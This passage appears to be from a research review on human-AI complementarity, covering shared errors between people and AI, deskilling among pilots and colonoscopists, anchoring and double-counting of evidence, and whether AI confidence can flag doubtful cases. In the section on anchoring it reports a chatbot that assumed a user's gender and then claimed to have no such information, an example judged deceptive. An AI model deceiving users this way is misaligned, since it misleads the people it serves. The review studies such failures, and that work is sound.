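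In FACTS Search, people and the AI tended to fail on different kinds of questions, but their errors still overlapped. All 12 questions that only people got right needed a single fact, such as the title of an actress's oldest film. Those that only the AI got right required a chain of facts, such as the year a certain politician was born and then who won that year's presidential election. Both were wrong on 12 questions, compared with about seven expected by chance.

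In principle, these differences could be used to improve accuracy a lot. Someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or the people would have been right on 77.8% of the 952 questions. The best rule Xu and colleagues found, choosing between them based on their stated confidence, reached 69.3%, only 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone. The AI was often as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence did little to identify the questions on which people could have corrected it.

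The overlap may differ in size for professionals. The participants were experienced online workers, not chemists or fraud investigators, and experts might avoid many of the shared errors on graduate-level science but still make those on ambiguous questions. Xu and colleagues also chose sources on which they expected the AI to beat laypeople, so the mix of cases does not resemble that of any particular job. Participants' answers may not have been fully independent of AI either, because they could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

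### Forecasts and the attempt to prompt the overlap away

Two forecasters can both be wrong and still cancel out each other's errors, if one guesses too high and the other too low. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when this helps someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. In their model, the person's estimate and the AI's prediction both depend on the truth, and each has its own error. A person who knew exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth could benefit from any new information in them, however correlated the errors were.

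Without that knowledge, the correlation matters a great deal. Suppose the person knows only that the AI's prediction rises with the truth to at least some degree. If the errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, the person can follow a rule that is certain to improve the estimate on average, by moving it slightly towards whatever is surprising in the AI's prediction. If the errors may be positively correlated, such a rule exists only when

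γ < δ × (variance of the person's error / variance of the person's estimate)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth. If δ is 0.4 and a quarter of the variance in an expert's estimates is error, γ must be below 0.1. For a better expert, with only a tenth, it must be below 0.04. The better the expert, the less shared error is tolerable, and for experts the model therefore makes overlap a more serious obstacle than it is for novices.

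Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors on two sets of real questions, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. One set was ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts on questions from prediction markets and statistical series. The other had questions about the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the experiments.

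The first figure is a very high correlation, which can reflect an unpredictable world rather than a shared blind spot. For example, two forecasters who can't know how a fair coin will land may both give heads a 50% chance on every toss, and their errors will then be identical. The raw forecasts are also oddly inaccurate. People's mean squared error (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome) is 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. A statistical correction lowers people's error to 0.154. The lower figure for the experiments is probably the better guide to how far people and AI misjudge the same things.

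Byun and Wilder tried to reduce the overlap by changing the AI's instructions. They asked it to predict and correct people's errors, to argue against the expected view, to depart from its own first reasoning or from the reasons people had given, or to work from different information. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and questions, when the AI argued against the expected view of the experiments. Asking it to correct people's errors on ForecastBench raised the correlation to 0.995.

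In the one success, the contrarian predictions were less accurate than the AI's ordinary ones, with a mean squared error of 0.0351 instead of 0.0285. But combining them with people's forecasts gave a slightly lower error (0.00490) than combining the ordinary predictions with those forecasts (0.00510) or using people's corrected forecasts alone (0.00524). Byun and Wilder argue that developers will need to train models for useful differences instead of asking for them in a prompt.

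### Predicting the AI's failures from what a question demands

Comparisons like these need the right answers, which nobody has for new cases. But if people and AI systems find the same cases difficult, a person might be able to predict whether the AI will fail on a new one. Lexin Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in a 2024 *Nature* study, using simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where difficulty can be estimated from a measure like the number of digits. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) report that the models' success in that study fell along a smooth S-shaped curve as difficulty rose. They conclude that human and AI errors are correlated if one finds a good measure of difficulty. Such a measure is hard to find outside arithmetic, because few tasks come with anything as simple as a number of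 digits.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offered a more general measure called ADeLe. It rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and working out what other people believe. The AI model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions using written guidelines, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of five people. The researchers then tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, on the questions and trained a simple program for each model to predict its success from the ratings.

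The test of the predictions pairs a question that the AI model got right with one that it got wrong, and measures how often the prediction program gives the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would be right half the time. The average, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 84% for questions from familiar tasks, 81% for tasks that the program had not trained on and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. The lower scores are for questions that were new to the prediction program, but these may not have been new to the AI model.

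These results are only indirect evidence that AI systems and people find the same questions hard. Each level of demand is meant to be one that about a tenth as many people could meet as the level below, but the researchers rated the questions without measuring who failed on each one. Romero and colleagues have begun to address this by adjusting the scales to fit results from school and reasoning tests. They find that AI models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities, so a question that is hard for people because it needs an obscure fact may not be hard for AI models.

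ADeLe also rates how unusual a question is separately from its other demands, so researchers can test whether a model fails because a question is unusual or because it is hard. In existing benchmarks, unusual questions tend to be harder, so lower accuracy on them is weak evidence that novelty causes the failures. A fair test would compare common and unusual questions that have the same ratings on everything else. The rating is also only a guess at whether the training data contained similar material.

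An AI that can easily answer a question may underestimate how hard it is for people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked language models to judge the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All of them had trouble identifying the hard ones, and GPT 5.4, the most advanced, tended to underestimate difficulty. A helper with this weakness could answer well and still fail to identify where its user most needs a careful explanation.

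### Problems that people could not solve

The strongest evidence that AI systems and people find different cases hard comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) lists the proof among the developments that alarmed many in the AI industry. The problem had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, so it was among the hardest problems for people. It was also novel, since nobody had a proof from which the AI could learn.

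This success rules out a general rule that AI fails wherever people fail. It is compatible with the overlap that Xu and colleagues measured, because a positive correlation allows many exceptions and one success doesn't show how often AI fails on similarly hard problems. Alpöge also guided the early work, so the proof was not a test of the AI working alone.

One explanation is that mathematical answers can be checked. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can mark each attempt, as it can for many problems in mathematics and coding, and less well when success is vaguely defined or takes years to confirm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests,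 expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models were still improving fast but remained weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

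Checkability explains a good deal, but the examples of writing a publishable research paper and designing a useful evaluation don't show AI failing at things people find easy, since most people couldn't do them either. Checkability also doesn't explain why the AI missed single-fact questions in FACTS Search, which have definite answers that people found. A better explanation needs at least two separate factors: whether developers could train the AI on many marked examples of that kind of case, and whether the case contains enough evidence for anyone to get it right.

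Whether an answer can be checked also affects what happens after the AI fails. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the computer would have caught an invalid step even if Alpöge and Claude had both overlooked it. When a doctor and an AI both miss a fracture, there is no such check, and the doctor may learn of the mistake only when the patient comes back in pain.

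## How using an AI helper can weaken the skill needed when it fails

The comparisons of people and AI systems so far treat a person's skill as fixed, but skill changes with use. If doctors get worse at reading X-rays after a year of using an AI helper, they and the helper will more often misread the same X-ray, even if the helper and the X-rays haven't changed.

### From less practice to less skill

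When an AI helper takes over some cases, or part of the work on each case, such as spotting suspicious areas, the person practises that work less. Unused skills fade, some much faster than others. Skills needed only in rare cases are especially likely to fade, because the person had little practice in them to begin with.

How much practice people lose depends on which cases the helper takes. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 X-rays a year, 50 of which show a rare fracture, and a new helper starts reading 90% of them. If the helper's share is random, the radiologist will see the rare fracture about five times a year instead of 50. If the helper leaves every unusual-looking X-ray to the radiologist, the radiologist may still see all 50 but will get out of practice with the plain ones.

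*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which pilots learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. US rules reflect this difference, since a pilot can still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

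Skill loss is easy to confuse with two other problems. A trainee who has always worked with a helper may never have learned the skill, so a refresher course won't restore it. A skilled person may also stop paying attention, like a driver who looks at a phone while the car steers. One way to test for inattention is to tell people that the helper is off and give them time to settle. If they still do worse than they used to, inattention is a less likely explanation.

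### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation has the longest record, because autopilots and navigation computers have done much of the routine flying for decades. Casner and colleagues used a NASA simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots used varying amounts of automation to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away.

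Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the flying aids off, yet the group still flew well by hand. When flying without aids on arrival, they strayed from the assigned course on one of 48 occasions. They missed somewhat more speed and altitude targets than with the autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The pilots did worse at navigation. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon, and when they had to do so instead of using the navigation computer, only one completed the whole sequence without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and three descended below the published minimum height. Fifteen had tuned the radio equipment correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to operate it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

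The researchers also disabled the warnings for instrument faults without telling the pilots, then made some instruments give false readings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five never checked it against the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning, half of them at least four times.

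Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. However, the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that still navigated by hand, so nobody can tell how far the pilots' skills had fallen. Diagnosing a strange fault may always have been hard for them.

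### Does more automation make failures worse?

People may cope worse with a failure when the system had been doing more of the work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this view in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the view is called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. More automation went with better performance while the system worked and worse performance when it failed.

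Nine of the experiments tested what happened when the automation failed completely, and in five of them people did worse the more automation they'd had. The average rank correlation was −0.34, where −1 would mean that more automation always made performance worse. The harm seemed greatest when the system moved from interpreting information to choosing what to do, but few experiments tested that step. Most participants were students who had learned the task for the experiment, so the results are better evidence about people being unprepared to take over than about people losing a skill through years of disuse.

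Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator. With more automation, the operators handled failures no worse and scored better on a measure of how well they understood the situation. Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure was in a valve, while the software that guided the operators through their procedures kept working. Working software could well make a stuck valve easier to manage. Wickens and colleagues added that the operators' own ratings did show the predicted pattern, and that the study may have had too few crews to detect an effect on performance.

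The objection about the valve is strong, but the effect remains untested in experienced professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces. The use of today's general-purpose AI is even less like the original experiments. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that the classic results came from people trained for a narrow task, whereas untrained people now use AI to gather information, analyse it, decide and act. It is unknown whether the effect becomes stronger or weaker in these conditions.

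### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence on medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's quality is therefore the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An AI helper marks suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

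In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI helper for colonoscopy in late 2021. The helper was then automatically on for some days and off for others. The researchers looked at 1,443 examinations done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the helper arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the helper arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

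Before the AI helper was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 0.69 times what they had been.

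In the same later period, the doctors' detection rate with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% they managed without it but no better than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before they had a helper. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may also have come from doctors performing worse in the unaided examinations used for comparison.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the helper's effect from the many other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises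 concerns about this missing record and about differences between the two groups of patients. She also notes that overall detection was low, at 25.7%, compared with a target of 35% in the United States. However, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and that difference would tend to raise detection.

Even if the helper caused the drop, lost skill seems an unlikely explanation. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and after the helper arrived they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Three months of that seems too little to reduce their ability. They may instead have begun to search less actively, even on days without the marks. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps. In a letter about the study,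 van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more benign possibility, that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall.

### Results from Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies tested for a decline and found none.

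*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Their odds of finding one were 0.93 times as high as before, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore looks unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller one is possible. The Polish interval, 0.53 to 0.89, is also consistent with a smaller loss.

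The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. Since AI had not raised the experienced doctors' detection rate, they may never have depended on it.

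The Japanese study ran for three years in a hospital that had the helper in half of its endoscopy rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues report in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide some loss of skill from using the helper.

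### Is the loss larger on hard or rare cases?

The effect of lost skill on joint failure depends heavily on which cases people get worse at. In the earlier example, 10% of X-rays show faint fractures, and the doctor and the AI each err on 41% of those and 1% of the rest. Suppose the doctor's error rate on faint fractures rises by ten percentage points. If the two still work separately, joint failures rise from about 17 to 21 per 1,000 X-rays. The same rise on the other 90% of X-rays would add less than one. But if the AI breaks down altogether, a ten-point rise adds 90 errors per 1,000 X-rays when it affects the ordinary ones and only ten when it affects the faint ones.

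It's unclear whether using a helper weakens skill more on rare cases or on ordinary ones. Skill on rare cases may fade more because people get little practice with them and they often require the kind of reasoning that faded fastest in the pilots in the 1971 experiment. But someone who already misses most faint fractures has little skill at finding them to lose, so a helper may mainly weaken their skill on ordinary cases.

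None of these studies is conclusive. The pilots in the 747 simulator had more trouble with navigation and rare faults than with hand-flying, but these are different tasks rather than easy and hard versions of the same task, and there were no earlier scores to compare. In the Polish data, the doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas (the type most likely to become cancer) per examination before the helper was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. Advanced adenomas are much rarer than ordinary ones. The doctors also found cancer in six examinations before and eight after.

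The doctors appeared to get worse at finding ordinary adenomas but not at finding advanced ones, which are rare and serious. But many advanced adenomas are large, so they may be easier to see than ordinary ones. The numbers are also so small that the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half in the rate at which doctors found them.

The Polish detection rate excluded sessile serrated lesions, which would make a better test because they are often flat and easy to overlook. Levartovsky and Kopylov raised this in a letter. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the decline could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, and said that clinical trials should test this.

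In the Japanese data, Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without the helper (31) than with it (16), in groups of equal size. They suspect that the helper's marks draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the helper was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. The team thinks it more likely that the two groups of patients differed. Either way, the comparison concerns what happens while the helper is on, so it can't show whether doctors lose skill on serious cases.

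### Can the helper teach?

A helper might also build the skill that people fear it erodes. A doctor who has seen the software mark a hundred flat, pale growths may learn to spot the next one alone. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, argues that this happens for doctors who are already proficient, and compares the helper to a GPS, which is useful only to someone who can drive. The editorial also says the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In Japan, the doctors with low detection rates showed no significant improvement when working without AI, so they seem to have learned less than their colleagues, even though they had more to learn.

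The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The last figure is inflated because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations after the removal. In an analysis that allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the removal were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times as high). The AI improved their results while it was on, but there is little sign that it taught them anything lasting. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later colonoscopies from doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six doctors. An experiment on learning to code with AI, described later with the evidence on code assistants, looks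 more closely at whether learners acquire a skill in the first place.

### Practice without AI

If skills weaken from disuse, regular practice may preserve them. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the helper off and track performance with and without it separately, but neither tested their proposal. The Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, so if AI did cause their decline, those days did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI and did not get worse, but no group there used AI all the time, so nobody knows whether the unaided work protected them. A proper test would randomly assign doctors different amounts of practice without AI.

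What people practise probably matters as much as how much they practise. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the simulated faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar faults. Turning a helper off on random days has a similar weakness, because most cases will be ordinary. If the radiologist who reads 5,000 X-rays a year, 50 of them with the rare fracture, worked without the helper one day in 20, only two or three of the X-rays read unaided each year would show that fracture.

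A hospital could instead collect old X-rays of the rare fracture and mix them with ordinary ones in a practice set. The radiologist could read 50 of them in a few days, and no patient would suffer if she missed one. Like a plant simulator, though, the set can't include a kind of case that nobody has seen before.

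## How a wrong AI answer changes what people do, and whether the AI can warn them

A wrong AI answer can lead a doctor to misread an X-ray they would have read correctly alone. Neither skill loss nor the case being hard for both doctor and AI explains such an error. It is a reliance effect, a change in the decision caused by seeing or trusting the AI's output. The AI could help prevent these errors by flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong and leaving them to the doctor, but only if it can identify those cases.

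### Anchoring and reduced search

Anchoring means starting from an answer someone else has supplied and not moving far enough from it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which people had to name a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer. Google's model Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Three people each built on a different name and birth year that Gemini had filled in, and arrived at three different wrong directors. Gemini's own final answer was right, but they didn't see it.

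A plausible reason can mislead people as much as a wrong fact. In another example from Shi and colleagues, a chatbot gave an answer that presumed its user was a man, then told the user it had no information about the user's gender. Three people working alone all correctly judged this deceptive. Of three others who saw a list of possible answers with a reason for each, two chose "not deceptive". The researchers picked both examples from the cases where help changed people's answers most, so the examples show how the harm happens but not how often it does.

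People may also look less carefully for problems once an answer seems finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. On some tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, one that the available checks didn't reveal, and on others the checks visibly failed. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They did check the code, but mostly with generic tests that could not have exposed the problem. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, 12 of 24 participants fixed it, compared with only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, but the extra care people take after a failure may wear off quickly.

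### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a careful person can go wrong by treating the AI's answer as a second opinion when it rests on evidence they have already considered. Suppose a smooth bone outline on an X-ray suggests no fracture, but the patient's pain suggests a fracture slightly more strongly. The doctor is about to decide, correctly, that the bone is broken. The AI has seen only the outline and reports no fracture. If the doctor treats that report as new evidence, they count the outline twice, so it outweighs the pain and they miss the fracture.

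Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this mistake, known as correlation neglect, does more harm than the AI's new information does good. In their model, people estimate a quantity, such as the size of a tumour. Suppose each piece of evidence gives the size with an average squared error of 1, and the errors are unrelated. A doctor has eight pieces, plus general knowledge of tumours worth another two. If the doctor weighs these properly, the average squared error is 1/10, or 0.100.

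Now an AI reports an estimate based on five pieces of evidence, four of which the doctor has already used. A doctor who thinks all five are new gives the AI's estimate a weight of five, for a total weight of 15. The four shared pieces therefore each count twice, and doubling a piece's weight quadruples its contribution to the squared error. General knowledge contributes 2, the doctor's four unshared pieces 4, the shared pieces 16 and the AI's new piece 1. The squared error is 23/15², or 0.102. This is slightly worse than before the doctor saw the AI's estimate, even though the AI added a new piece of evidence.

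In general, write g for the worth of general knowledge, h and a for the person's and the AI's pieces of evidence, and λ for the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With T = g + h + a,

error with the AI = 1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is what the error would be if no evidence overlapped, and the second is the penalty for the overlap. The person's error alone is 1/(g + h). Comparing the two shows that if λ is below one half, even a weak AI improves the estimate. If λ is above one half, the AI helps only when

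a > (g + h) × (2λ − 1)

In the example, λ is 0.8, so the AI would need more than six pieces of evidence. If it had ten, eight of them shared, the doctor's error would fall to 0.090. But the AI's estimate, combined with general knowledge alone, would have an error of 0.083, so the doctor would do better to simply adopt that estimate.

Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays roughly constant as AI models improve, provided they use the same pool of information. A better model of the same X-ray would then still lead to double counting, though its greater accuracy might outweigh the harm. They recommend training AI to predict what people miss. They assume that people ignore the overlap completely, but a doctor who knows that the AI saw only the X-ray may well allow for it. λ also measures how much evidence the person and the AI share, which may differ from how much their errors overlap.

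### What happened when people saw the AI's help

Shi and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far of people's judgements with and without this kind of help, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, cultural knowledge, deception by chatbots, and plans that a household robot should refuse to carry out. For each item, three people worked alone and three worked with each kind of help, and the study used each group's most common answer.

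For the first kind of help, people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason. They didn't see which was Sonnet's top answer. For the second kind, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into subtasks, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Before seeing any help, people were about as accurate as the models, and the errors of people and models had a φ (the rescaled covariance) of 0.41. The two models' errors were more alike, with a φ of 0.60. People were therefore potentially a better check on either model than the other model was. On 12.7% of all items, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong.

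The table gives people's accuracy with and without help. The rows for items the model got right and for joint failures are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Alone | With Sonnet's list | Alone | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that model got right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Items that model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
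| Both wrong, share of all items | 22% | 28% | 23% | 29% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. With Sonnet's list, the excess joint error rose from about 9 to 14 percentage points. The figures imply that the correlation (φ) between a model's errors and those of the people it helped was about 0.62 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. These people's errors matched those of the model helping them at least as closely as the two models' errors matched each other.

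People often missed the right answer even when it was on the AI's list. In a dataset about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. People working alone recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe robot plans, compared with 81.2% using Sonnet's list and 84.9% using Gemini's subtasks.

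Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed. But a less able group would probably have done worse on all the items, whereas the people with help did worse only on those the model got wrong, as they would if they relied on it. A problem that is harder to dismiss is that "wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when tested alone, which may differ from what people saw. On two of the datasets, the tested model could search the web but the helper could not. This may partly explain why Sonnet's list lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions.

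The effect may be larger or smaller in other work, because the researchers chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes, and both models are weaker than today's best. In one dataset, on bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

### Why a better helper is harder to check

People trust a helper less after watching it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them $0.50 each time it succeeded. Bids averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

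The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) explores a similar idea, that people judge an AI by what is hard for humans, so a mistake on an easy task would make them doubt it on every task. But the average bid was $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI did show signs of an effect. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice, so neither made the tool seem less predictable.

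Joint failure depends more on whether people learn to distrust the tool on the diagrams it gets wrong. An average bid can't show that, because someone who bids low on every diagram could have the same average as someone who bids low only on the risky ones. The participants also saw every error, whereas a doctor who misses the same faint fractures as the AI sees few of its mistakes and so has little reason to trust it less.

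As a helper improves, visible errors become rarer still, and checking pays off less often. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes this as the "human-AI contracting paradox", a result by the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Suppose an employer pays a worker R for each correct result, and the AI errs with probability p. Extra effort helps only when the AI is wrong, so if it raises the worker's chance of catching an error by Δq, it raises expected pay by

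R × p × Δq

To keep a purely self-interested worker equally careful, R must therefore grow in proportion to 1/p. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the reward must be 50 times as large. More complex payment schemes can slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy must still grow without limit as errors become rare.

One proposed remedy is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a small random share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. The reward for care then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than on how often the AI errs by itself. But the planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because a radiologist who learns to catch obvious planted mistakes may be no better at noticing when the AI misses a faint fracture.

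The argument also assumes that only pay motivates the worker, which is a poor description of most doctors. And results can improve even when people check less. If an AI errs on 5% of cases and the person catches half of the errors, 2.5% of results are wrong. If a better AI errs on 0.5% of cases and the person stops checking, only 0.5% are wrong.

The direct evidence that better AI can lead to worse decisions comes from an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Harvard D3, a research institute, summarises its hypothesis as a risk that workers with a very good AI end up "falling asleep at the wheel". According to a popular book that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, but Collins questions that reading. The claim that recruiters put in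 less effort with better AI is easier to accept than the claim that this outweighed the better advice.

### Can the AI flag its doubtful cases?

If people can't stay alert on every case, the AI could flag the cases they should check. It would estimate the chance that each answer is right, called its confidence, and leave the decision to the person when that confidence is low. To get this estimate from a language model, researchers either prompt it for a number or ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree.

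An AI's confidence can be good in two separate ways. It can be calibrated, which means it matches how often the AI is right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Confidence can also discriminate, which means it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers often measure this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

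Deferral, or handing cases to a person, depends mainly on discrimination, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones and is measured by AUROC. An AI that is right on 95% of X-rays and reports 95% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help a doctor choose which X-rays to check. An AI that reports 70% confidence on every right answer and 60% on every wrong one is poorly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1, and a doctor who reread every X-ray below 65% would review every error.

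In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Suppose a hospital uses an AI with an AUROC of 0.73, which misreads 50 of 1,000 X-rays and flags the 100 readings it is least confident about. If its confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, it would flag about 16 of the 50 errors. The doctor would also have to reread 84 correct answers, and might be reassured by the lack of a flag on the other 34 errors.

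Shi and colleagues tested deferral by writing rules that chose between the model's answer and the people's. Always choosing correctly would have raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the model or the people alone, whichever was better. Some combinations did help, such as on the factual questions, where Sonnet and people were each right about 80% of the time and the best rule was right 86.2% of the time.

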